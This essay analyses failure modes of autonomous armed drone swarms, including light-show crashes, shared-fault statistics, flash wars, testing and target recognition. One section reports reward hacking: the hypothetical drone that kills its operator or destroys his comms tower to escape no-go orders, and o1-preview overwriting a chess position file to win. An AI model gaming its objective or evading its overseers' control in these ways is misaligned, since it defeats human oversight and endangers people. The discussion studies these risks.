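Drones exchange data by radio, and distance, hills or jamming can cut the link. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether a drone that loses its link will carry on, wait, return or land. A lost link can also split the group. If a commander calls off an attack and only 60 of 100 drones receive the order, the other 40 may continue. Jamming is normal in war. According to Chomsky, Anduril acknowledged that Altius and an earlier version of Ghost struggled under electronic warfare in Ukraine, which left many drones there with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent.

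False position data can be worse than none. A drone can detect that it has lost satellite navigation, but an enemy who spoofs the signal makes the receiver calculate a wrong position that looks valid. If the spoofing shifts every drone's position by the same 300 metres, the formation stays intact, and drones that compare positions with one another find nothing wrong. Only an independent check, such as matching the camera image to a map, would reveal the error.

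Swarms can also fail when dividing up targets. Suppose each drone keeps a list of who is attacking what and updates it from the others' messages. Drone A claims a truck, but drone B doesn't receive the message and claims it too. If both attack the truck, the swarm wastes a drone. The error is more dangerous if B arrives after A has destroyed the truck and B's software selects the nearest similar object, which could be an ambulance that has come for the wounded. This can happen even when both drones follow their rules, because B's list is out of date.

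A mistake can also spread from one drone to the rest if they share sightings, as drones could in the Swedish demonstration. For example, one drone may label a bus as an armoured vehicle, and the others may use that label without checking it. Sharing can also correct mistakes, because a second drone may see the bus from a better angle. But if both drones run the same image classifier, they may misclassify the bus for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

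Finally, a group can behave in ways that nobody programmed into any single drone. Army ants sometimes walk in a circle until they die, because each ant follows the one in front. A swarm might form a similar loop if its drones are programmed to fly towards any area where others have reported targets. One false report would draw in several drones, and if the same clutter on the ground confused them too, their false reports would draw in more. Testers would never see this if they flew each drone alone.

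A swarm can still be at least as dependable as one large drone, because it can lose several members and finish its task. This is a large part of its appeal, but the advantage depends on units failing independently. It largely disappears in a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many units fail at once.

### Two drone shows in Australia

The best-observed mass failures of drones happened at light shows, where large numbers of drones fly in front of thousands of cameras. Show drones run identical software, though they are not a swarm in the strict sense.

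On the evening of 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off over Sydney's Cockle Bay for the Vivid Sydney festival. Shortly afterwards, some began to leave the formation and fall. The operator, the British company Skymagic, lost 89 drones. According to DroneXL (2026), 83 fell into the water and six onto the boardwalk, and no one was injured.

According to Skymagic, the radio environment changed unexpectedly after take-off and made the drones' position data less accurate, which caused some of them to start a failsafe landing. Because they were flying over a harbour, they came down in the water. The pilots then ordered the whole fleet to stop in the air, checked that it was stable and brought the unaffected drones back. Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video* quotes the company's assurance that it had tested the drones, rehearsed the show and run pre-flight checks, but these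 steps could not have caught a change that came after take-off.

It is still unclear what changed the radio environment. Man of Many's *RIP to the 89 Vivid Drones That Plunged Into Sydney Harbour* reports that the head of the state tourism agency said there had been no deliberate interference. Skymagic said it was still investigating all possibilities. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2026) expects to finish its own investigation in the last quarter of 2026, and until then the explanation depends largely on the operator's account.

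The number of losses shows that the drones didn't fail independently. Even if each of the 1,000 had a separate 1% chance of failing, Skymagic would have expected to lose about ten, and losing 89 would have been practically impossible. Nobody has explained why those drones came down and the other 900 or so did not. A harbour worker saw the first ones drop on the southern side of the bay, according to Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay*. That would fit interference stronger in one place, but it is only one man's recollection. He also said that a drone fell within metres of people he was with, while a festival spokesperson told SBS News that, to their knowledge, no drones had landed outside the exclusion zone.

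An earlier accident in Melbourne is much better understood. On 14 July 2023 an operator launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour and lost 427 of them. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) identifies wind as the common cause of the losses. The manufacturer's wind limit was 15.6 knots. The pilot had measured 12 to 14 knots at ground level, but the wind in the show area was more than twice the limit. The control software was calculating the wind speed from the drones' movements and displaying it in a corner of the pilot's screen, but it gave no alarm, and the pilot didn't know the display existed.

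Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 were out of position, and 78 more followed in the next half-minute. The group then moved automatically towards the show area. The drones flew about 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so those that drifted hit others. The wind affected many drones at once, which is a common-cause failure, and the collisions added a cascading failure, in which one drone's failure causes another's. The pilot tried twice to make all the drones hold position. The first command failed because the pilot hadn't selected any drones to receive it, and the second reached those still connected. Within about another minute, the computer lost contact with almost 400 drones in 20 seconds.

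The pilot could also have ordered every drone to return to the launch site, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau notes that this would probably have caused many more collisions. Returning home is a sensible failsafe for a single drone but not for 500 that can't detect each other. Australian academics Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and give far less attention to what an aircraft should do after one. The problem is harder for armed drones, because one that lands leaves a warhead on the ground, one that returns may endanger its own side, and one that carries on may hit the wrong target.

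Unlike the drones in these shows, members of a military swarm could sense one another, avoid collisions and fill gaps, which might have saved many of the Melbourne drones. But they would also exchange targets and sightings, so errors could spread without physical contact. Show operators choose the site and the evening, rehearse, and keep the public out of the area below. An army has to fly where the enemy is, and the enemy will try to cause the kind of radio trouble that Skymagic reported. The shows are therefore good evidence that one condition can disable many identical drones within minutes, but they are a poor guide to how often this would happen in combat.

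### Why the average misleads

Suppose an army sends 100 drones to attack 100 vehicles. Each drone has a 1% chance of striking the wrong thing, and the errors are independent, meaning that one drone's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The expected number of wrong strikes is 100 × 0.01, or one. The chance that every drone gets it right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 63%. Ten or more wrong strikes would occur only about once in 13 million missions.

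Now suppose that the drones' only errors come from a shared fault, such as an image classifier that mistakes snow-covered buses for missile launchers, and that 1% of missions trigger it. The expected number of wrong strikes per mission is still one (1% of 100), but all 100 drones hit the wrong target when the fault is triggered, and none do otherwise.

Real fleets will have both shared and independent faults. The last row of the table assumes that a tenth of each drone's 1% error rate comes from a shared fault and the rest from independent ones.

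| Source of the errors | Expected wrong strikes | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults only | 1 | 63% | about 1 in 13 million |
| One shared fault only | 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Nine-tenths independent, one-tenth shared | about 1 | about 60% | about 1 in 1,000 |

The mixed fleet would look almost the same as the independent one in everyday use, with a wrong strike in about six missions out of ten. Yet its chance of a mass error is about 13,000 times higher, and nearly all of that risk comes from the small shared part. An army that knew only the average error rate could not tell the three fleets apart. If it counted how many missions had gone wrong, it would rate the fleet with only a shared fault as by far the safest, at least until the fault appeared. Trials may not reveal the fault, since there is about a 61% chance that it would never appear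 in 50 missions.

Each of the three fleets would make about 1,000 wrong strikes over 1,000 missions, but the average is not enough to compare them, because wrong strikes can do more harm when they happen together. An army can investigate a single wrong strike and change the software before the next mission, but it has no time to do that between 100 simultaneous ones. Those strikes could also overwhelm the hospitals in one town, and the other side might reasonably take them for a deliberate attack.

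The example is deliberately extreme, because a shared fault may not affect every drone. Sydney lost about 9% of its fleet and Melbourne about 85%. But even a fault affecting 9% of a 100-drone attack would cause nine wrong strikes at once. Independent errors at the 1% rate would do that only about once in a million missions.

### Variety, smaller groups and staggered release

One remedy is to run different software on different drones. If half of the 100 drones use a second supplier's program, and each program has an independent 1% chance of a fault that makes all its drones err, the chance that all 100 err falls from 1% to 0.01%. The chance that at least 50 err rises from 1% to about 2%, so mass errors would happen about twice as often, but nearly all of them would involve 50 drones instead of 100. The average number of drones that err stays at one.

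This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the two programs fail independently. Two suppliers may have trained their classifiers on similar pictures, and both programs may depend on the same satellite signals. Varied software also doesn't help against a physical limit. In Melbourne, the manufacturer's other models had the same wind limit as the ones that crashed. Variety also adds more connections between systems, and the Navy's drone boats reportedly failed because of problems with such connections. An army would have to test the combinations as well as the separate products, which reduces the benefit.

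Limiting the number of drones in an attack caps the damage, since ten drones can make at most ten wrong strikes. But a commander who still has 100 targets will fly ten missions instead of one. Splitting the attack this way helps if whatever triggers the error varies between missions, as weather and local jamming do, because it is then unlikely to affect all ten groups. If the trigger stays the same, like the shape of the local buses, every group will make the same mistake unless someone notices it after the first mission.

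Staggered release gives people a chance to notice a fault before every drone has been sent. In the example with only a shared fault, the army could send ten drones and look at the results before deciding whether to send the other 90. If it always recognised the fault in time, the expected number of wrong strikes would fall from one to 0.1. The Melbourne operator adopted a similar approach after its accident. It now flies single drones to measure the wind before a show, and the crew decides at several points in the launch sequence whether to continue.

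This is harder in combat. The army needs another drone or a video link to find out what a one-way drone hit, and an operator watching many drones may not have time to study the footage. The first group may also not encounter the conditions that trigger the fault. Above all, waiting gives the enemy time to scatter, take cover or start jamming. Against a fixed target such as an ammunition depot, the delay may do little harm. But armies want swarms partly because many drones arriving together can overwhelm a defence, and if they attack all at once, nobody has time to learn from the first few strikes.

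## Failures that have been imagined but not observed

People debating autonomous weapons also discuss three failures that nobody has publicly documented. In one, a drone attacks its operator because he keeps it from scoring points. In another, the automated forces of two countries exchange fire before either government has decided to fight. In the last, someone releases thousands of cheap drones that pick out people by their appearance and kill them. Some of these are much more speculative than others, and each depends on conditions that may not hold.

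### The drone that attacks its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary, which Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, presented it as a simulated test. In the story, an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final go or no-go. Because training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, it treated no-go decisions as interference and attacked the operator. Gizmodo Australia reported the second half of the story, in which the drone lost points for killing the operator and instead destroyed the communication tower he used to stop it.

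The story went viral as news of a real simulation. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) reported the Air Force's denial that it had ever run one. Hamilton then said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* reported his further comment that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

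The mechanism behind the story is real, although the story is not evidence that any drone has done this. Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. It can happen in reinforcement learning, where a program tries many actions and training strengthens those that raise its score. The score is only a stand-in for what the engineers want, so some actions may raise it without achieving the goal.

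Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each of ten missile sites it destroys, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. The drone scores 70 if it obeys, but it can score 100 by killing the operator first and then destroying all ten. If the engineers deduct 50 points for killing him, that plan scores only 50, but the drone can still score 100 by destroying the communications tower instead. Deducting points for every site destroyed without permission would remove both incentives, though software that could forge permission might then score higher by doing so.

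*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko et al., 2025) describes a similar case. Researchers at Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. In some games, without any suggestion from the researchers, OpenAI's o1-preview gave itself a winning position by overwriting the file that stored the position of the pieces.

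A drone could do what Hamilton described only if it were allowed to fire unless an operator stopped it, as Patriot is in its automatic mode. If it needed approval for every shot, it could not have fired at its operator, and killing him would have left it unable to attack anything else. Engineers can prevent this by putting the approval in a separate circuit that the targeting software can't override.

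The drone would also have to discover the trick. If it learned everything in a simulator, the simulator would have to include the operator or the tower as a possible target, and hitting it would have to stop the no-go messages. A general-purpose model might discover the trick without such training, as the chess players did. But the software in the Swedish demonstrations ranks vehicle sightings using a formula that people wrote, and it has no apparent way to plan an attack on its own chain of command.

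A less dramatic version of the problem seems more likely. If a simulator awards points for hits and deducts points for delay, training may produce a drone that fires before it has a clear view, or one that attacks burnt-out tanks because the simulator counts them as tanks. Testers could easily mistake either fault for ordinary inaccuracy.

### A war that neither government intended

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term "flash war" for a spiral of automated attacks and counter-attacks that is too fast for people to interrupt. Suppose two rival navies keep crewless boats and aircraft near a disputed island, and both have authorised them to return fire without asking. A flash war might then go like this:

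1. A software fault makes one of the first navy's boats speed towards the other fleet.
2. The second navy's system classifies the boat as an attacker and sinks it.
3. The first navy's other boats receive data about the loss. Their rules allow them to fire at the vessel that launched the missile and at any nearby vessel that could launch another.
4. The second fleet applies similar rules to its own losses. Each round brings in more launchers, and eventually a ship with a crew.
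5. Officers on both sides are still trying to understand the first loss. They can see that the enemy is firing at them, but not that it began with a fault.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which only the first boat malfunctions. In a variant, leaders program stricter red lines into their drone fleets to look strong during negotiations. One violation then triggers a response that crosses a deeper red line, and leaders who want to reverse the process look weak at home.

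An exchange of fire between autonomous weapons grows only if each shot provokes more than one return shot on average. At 1.5 return shots, there would be about 58 times as much fire after ten rounds. At 0.5, the exchange would die out after about two shots in total. The rules of engagement largely determine how many return shots each shot provokes. A system that may shoot down incoming missiles but may not attack whatever launched them gives the other side little to respond to. This is one reason to worry less about a ship's close-in gun than about a fleet authorised to retaliate.

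The usual comparison is with the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) recounts that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% within minutes and recovered in less than an hour. That September, US market regulators reported that an automated program had begun selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts when traders were already nervous. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. When other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, volume rose and the first program sold faster. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

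The crash shows that automated systems can produce a bad result together even when each follows its rules. But an exchange can halt all trading at once, and the exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades. Nobody can halt two hostile fleets at once or undo the sinking of a ship. However, ships and missiles are much slower than trading programs, and a fleet eventually runs out of ammunition. A missile may take minutes to arrive, so officers might have some time to intervene, though perhaps no more than the captain of the Vincennes had. The comparison with the crash fits cyberattacks better, because they have no flight time.

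### What the wargames found

The evidence on flash wars comes mostly from wargames. In 2020 the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which included a game set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and its allies all had many autonomous systems. According to a summary by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, China followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. After the blockade failed, China sank a crewless Japanese cargo ship and shot down crewless aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

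RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame", but the sequence of moves supports a somewhat different reading. The American and Japanese players sank the submarine because they had decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable, and no machine rushed them into it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation puts more weight on the confusing AI-directed blockade and on how easy it seemed to attack uncrewed vehicles. The game is therefore better evidence of misunderstanding between governments than of a flash war, and other players might have acted differently.

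*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with enough teams for statistical comparisons. It divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, each advising the US president in a crisis near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had trained. In the script, the president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired, causing casualties among Chinese maritime militia. The researchers also randomly varied whether China then escalated or tried to keep the status quo.

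The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on what the teams recommended. This is worrying, because one would hope for tighter rules on a less accurate weapon, but with about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. China's behaviour did affect the recommendations, which suggests that an accident need not lead automatically to war, because people pay attention to what the other side does next. But the game gave the teams time to do so, and the experiment did not test a flash war, in which they would not have that time.

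Keating took part in a related game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, playing an adviser to China's president on an AI system that could coordinate a fleet's defences. The players learned that the system had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group required a person to give the final order to fire, and none relaxed the rule as the crisis worsened. The script made the system malfunction and kill Americans anyway, so the game can't show how much protection the rule gives. It does suggest officials would be reluctant to create the conditions for a flash war. That reluctance might fade in a long war, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that as combat speeds up, commanders may come to see the human as a bottleneck.

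The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran another game, about how to prevent the first accident, in which American and Chinese crewless fleets met in the South China Sea. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the players concluded the United States should adopt safety rules for such vehicles even if China did not, because predictable behaviour by one side removes some of the confusion. Existing rules suit crewless boats poorly, since some require lookouts. Adopting new rules would make the first step of the scenario rarer, but it wouldn't slow the later ones.

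Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three language models against each other in 21 simulated crises, and Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) reports that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. But when League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran three versions of a border crisis, the models found ways out of the first two. They used nuclear weapons only in the third, where one side had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and also let the models make freeform moves, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's games mattered. Both sets of games test strategic decisions taken in turns, not what happens when targeting systems react to one another within seconds.

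The conditions for a large flash war do not seem to exist yet. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes American military AI as mostly narrow tools that help people process data. Even if crewless fleets started a battle, a nuclear war would need further decisions, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government will hand the launch decision to a machine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says the wider danger depends on second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack. A government that trusts those forces has less reason to act before it understands what happened. A small, fast clash that frightens two governments is therefore more plausible than an entire war fought at machine speed.

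### Slaughterbots

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about palm-sized drones that recognise people and kill them with a small explosive charge to the head. An executive in the film boasts that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers later use the drones against politicians and student activists. The drones work as their users intend, so making them more reliable would make the attack worse.

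The explosive is the least doubtful part of the scenario. In 2018, Swiss government researchers tested a three-gram shaped charge on a model head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving.

The main published dispute was about defences. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, replied in *IEEE Spectrum* that armies were already working on ways to jam, shoot down and ensnare small drones, and that even chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. Against the film's larger drones, which blast holes in walls to let the others in, he proposed layered defences. Russell and three co-authors answered that autonomous weapons could still plausibly become weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker who doesn't need a pilot for each drone can launch as many as he can afford.

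Scharre's point is strong for a building whose occupants expect an attack, but much weaker for a crowd in the street. Jamming would also be less effective than it is against piloted drones, because a drone that recognises targets on board can work without a radio link. But very small drones can't fly for long, so the attacker would still have to get thousands of them close to the city unnoticed.

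The film's price looks too low. Half of a city of one million is 500,000 people, so $25 million allows only $50 per drone, even if every drone kills someone. Small attack drones in Ukraine have reportedly cost several hundred dollars each. At $500 each, $25 million would buy 50,000 drones, and defences and misses would reduce the number of deaths further. That would still be an enormous massacre, so the error does little to weaken the film's warning.

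The biggest change since 2017 is the scale of production. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is transforming conflict and peace* reports that Ukraine's capacity reached nearly five million drones in 2025. Most of its small attack drones still have human pilots, and they are larger than the ones in the film. But a government could now plausibly obtain enough airframes, and the Swedish tests suggest that a cheap onboard computer can find a vehicle and guide a drone to it. Defences have also changed. Both armies in Ukraine now hang nets over roads, in line with Scharre's remark about chicken wire, though covering a whole city would be harder.

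Recognising a particular person remains harder than finding a vehicle. A drone needs a sharp view of the person's face, often while both are moving, and a photograph to compare it with. Hats, masks and poor light make this harder. Selecting anyone in a certain uniform is easier, and attacking any human figure is easier still. An army that wanted to obey the law of war could not use such a crude drone among civilians, but an attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible would have little reason to care about its mistakes.

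## What reliability means and how testing can show it

An army that cares about its mistakes needs to know how often its weapons will make them. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does what its users require, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. A claim that a drone is "99% reliable" means very little unless the manufacturer specifies what the drone must do, in what weather, against what kind of enemy and over how many flights. The manufacturer can also raise the figure without improving the drone, by requiring less of it or by limiting the claim to clear weather.

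### Qualities that people confuse with reliability

Suppose an army buys a small attack drone to destroy tanks. The contract requires only that the drone fly to given coordinates on a clear day and explode there, and it does so on 999 of 1,000 flights. The drone is reliable by that standard, even if it can't recognise a tank, crashes in fog and usually arrives after the tanks have left.

The accuracy of recognition software is how often its answers are right on a given set of images. If a drone's software labels 99 images in 100 correctly but its motor fails on every third flight, the drone is unreliable even though its software is accurate. Predictability is how well users can tell beforehand what the drone will do. A drone that mistakes every snow-covered bus for a tank is predictable on a snowy road, and a commander who knows about the fault can keep it away from buses. Robustness is how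 little the drone's performance changes when conditions do, so a drone that finds 40% of the tanks in sunshine, in snow and under jamming is robust, even though it misses most of them. Military effectiveness is whether the drone helps the commander achieve his aim. Cheap, erratic drones that miss seven times in eight can still be effective if a hundred of them force the enemy to keep his tanks hidden.

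These qualities overlap. A drone that is reliable on clear days is also fairly predictable in that weather, though nobody may know what it does in fog. But a test of one quality doesn't measure the others. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that finds targets in radar images, lists three separate goals: accuracy, robustness, and the ability to cope with types of target and sensor that were absent from the training data.

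A weapon can cause terrible harm even when it works reliably. On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk cruise missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times, citing CNN's account of preliminary findings, reports that the coordinates came from intelligence that nobody had updated since the school opened there. If so, the missile did what its users required, and testing the missile could not have prevented the strike.

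### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the army requires that a drone attack the wrong object on fewer than one mission in 1,000. Testers can work out how many missions in a row must go right before that claim is believable. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The testers want this chance to be small, at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence they are aiming for. Taking logarithms gives the number of trials, which they round up:

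n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this comes to 2,995 trials without a failure at 95% confidence and 1,609 at 80%. At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by p, so ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 takes about 300 trials and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

"95% confidence" means that a drone with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the drone is good enough. Good drones can also fail the test. A drone that fails once in 2,000 missions, half the failure rate the army allows, has only about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Testers can plan to allow one failure, but then they need about 4,740 trials for the same confidence. They can't run 2,995 trials, see one failure and dismiss it as a fluke.

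All of this assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the software stays the same. Each assumption is questionable for armed drones.

If an army flies 30 test missions with 100 drones each, it gets 3,000 flights but only 30 trials of any fault that makes all the drones fail together. At 95% confidence, 30 missions without a failure rule out such a fault only if it would appear on more than about 9.5% of missions.

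*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that tests of AI systems must be representative of real use as well as complete. Testing a drone once in every kind of weather and terrain might reveal little about its failure rate, because some conditions are far more common than others. The paper points out that when a supplier promises 99.9% accuracy, the customer takes this to mean accuracy in the place where the system will be used. Representative tests are easier to design for a railway, the paper's example, than for a future war whose location is unknown.

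Software changes are perhaps the most awkward problem in practice. Strictly speaking, trials of an old version don't count towards the reliability of a new one. An army that updated its drones every week would have to fly about 430 missions a day to give each version its 2,995 trials. Testers can instead run old recordings through the new version, which is quick and catches many new faults. But the recordings contain only past situations, and they can't show where a drone would have flown if it had made a different choice.

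According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), the Pentagon's core rules for buying software are not very specific about statistical criteria of this kind, but supplementary guidance from its AI office provides the detail.

### When most of the vehicles are civilian

When targets are rare, as they were for Patriot in 2003, even a low error rate can mean that a large share of attacks target the wrong objects. Suppose drones pass over 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military and the rest civilian. Their recogniser flags 95% of the military vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones. On average, it flags 47.5 military vehicles (95% of 50) and 19 civilian ones (2% of 950), so about 29% of the flagged vehicles are civilian (19 of 66.5).

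This recogniser gives the right answer for nearly 98% of the vehicles, but software that never flagged anything would be right for 95% of them. The share of flagged vehicles that are civilian also depends on the setting, even when the software stays the same. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, only about 2% of the flagged vehicles would be civilian, but if five were military, about 81% would be. A trial on a range full of tanks can therefore make a recogniser look much safer than it would be on a busy road.

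The same arithmetic is behind an argument for using autonomous weapons at sea. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a wartime zone that merchant ships and small boats have had time to leave. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, says people have told her that software would be good enough there if it could detect that something was present, even if it couldn't identify the ship. The reasoning is sound as long as the zone is empty of civilians. But such software would put a fishing boat that missed the warning, and the navy's own ships, in more danger than software that could identify them.

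A recogniser usually gives each object a score, and the software flags the object only if its score is above a chosen threshold. Engineers can reduce false attacks by raising that threshold. The table below uses invented figures for the same 1,000 vehicles, and its second row is the original example.

| Threshold | Military vehicles flagged | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
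|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (detects 99%, wrongly flags 10%) | 49.5 | 0.5 | 95 | 66% |
| Original (95%, 2%) | 47.5 | 2.5 | 19 | 29% |
| Strict (70%, 0.2%) | 35 | 15 | 1.9 | 5% |
| Very strict (40%, 0.02%) | 20 | 30 | 0.2 | 1% |

Moving from the original threshold to the strict one spares about 17 civilian vehicles and lets 12.5 more military ones escape. Better software could reduce both kinds of error at once, but changing the threshold only trades one for the other. To choose a threshold, an army has to judge how much error is tolerable, and it can't do that from statistics alone.

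The protection also depends on the scores meaning the same thing in the field as in the laboratory. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) proposes a way to check this for software that detects objects with lidar, a laser sensor common on self-driving cars. Engineers choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a limit in one condition, then apply the same threshold in another condition and estimate a range for the error rate there. They conclude that the error rate is still below the limit, that it isn't, or that the data are inconclusive. Inconclusive results would probably be common for a weapon entering a new theatre.

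### Why good results do not carry over

Engineers train target-recognition software on labelled pictures, and the training makes it rely on whatever features distinguish the labels in those pictures. Some of these features may have nothing to do with the target. If nearly all the pictures of tanks show sand and few of the others do, the software may come to depend on the sand.

A small change in viewpoint can be enough to make a recogniser fail. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports what Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force said in 2021 about an experimental target recogniser. Its first data came from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, while its confidence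 was 90%. A strict confidence threshold would have helped little, since many of the wrong answers must also have had high scores. The 25% came from a test, though Air Force Times later described it as accuracy "in real conditions". Simpson did not say how many images were used, and he blamed the training data, so the case is better evidence of how such software fails than of how often.

New terrain has caused similar trouble for Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI. It has since become a targeting platform that combines many kinds of intelligence and shows people possible targets. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson, who has written a book about the project, said that the software became good enough in deserts but fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine it couldn't recognise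 objects in snow or tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the Americans gathered new satellite images of Russian tank columns and had their suppliers retrain the software. The recovery is encouraging, but retraining took time in the opening days of the war, when accuracy mattered most.

Bad weather is a problem partly because there are too few pictures of it. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), which deals with software for spotting drones in flight, finds that existing image collections often have too little rain, snow and fog because such pictures are expensive to collect and label. Manson told The Wire China that one drop of sea spray can interrupt target tracking on drone boats with a single camera. A second lens can reduce that problem.

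An enemy makes these problems worse because he can choose the conditions. In random trials, a pattern of netting that confuses a recogniser may appear on only one vehicle in 1,000, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on every vehicle he has. He can also use decoys to cause the opposite error. An inflatable tank is meant to look as much like a tank as possible, so it may get a high score, and raising the threshold may remove more real tanks than false ones.

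The best recent measurement of how camouflage affects object detection comes from *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO. The researchers trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They scored it by mean average precision, a figure out of 100 that reflects how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates them. The score fell from 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and leaves lowered it most, to 54.1. Special camouflage that changes a vehicle's surface but leaves its outline visible lowered it least, to 75.4.

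The researchers then used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to copies of the training pictures. When a quarter of the training set was edited, the score on real camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, and the detector did no worse on the others. Drawing black bars across the vehicles raised the score to 62.6, so a good part of the gain came from practice with partly hidden objects. The test pictures were mostly close-ups from the ground in which a person could clearly see a vehicle, and the difficulty was in telling similar types apart. A drone that only has to distinguish tanks from buses has an easier job in that respect, but it would usually be much farther away.

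*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) states that a model validated only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves once an adversary is active. This goes a little too far. Good results from a quiet test range don't carry over well to combat, but poor results carry over fairly well, because a drone that does badly on the range will hardly do better under attack.

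Retraining can also make a detector better in one condition and worse in another. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, retrained civilian detectors on drone footage of Chinese cities and tested them on military scenes. By a similar measure, one of the best models improved from 18.7 to 25.8 on pictures taken from the air but dropped from 29.7 to 21.9 on pictures taken from the ground, a decline that tests on aerial pictures alone would have missed.

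### How good target recognition is now

Published figures are few, and most can't be compared because they measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that Maven's first software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy one week into combat trials in the Middle East. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy dropped below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

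The lower figure in the later report doesn't show that Maven got worse, because the objects, places and scoring may all have changed. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's staff found it hard to judge whether the software was better or worse than people, partly because they had no baseline for human performance. They also thought the comparison unfair, since the software could search far more territory than any analyst and leave people to check what it found. That is a reasonable defence of Maven as a search tool, but because it relies on people checking the results, it would be a poor defence of a drone that attacks whatever it finds.

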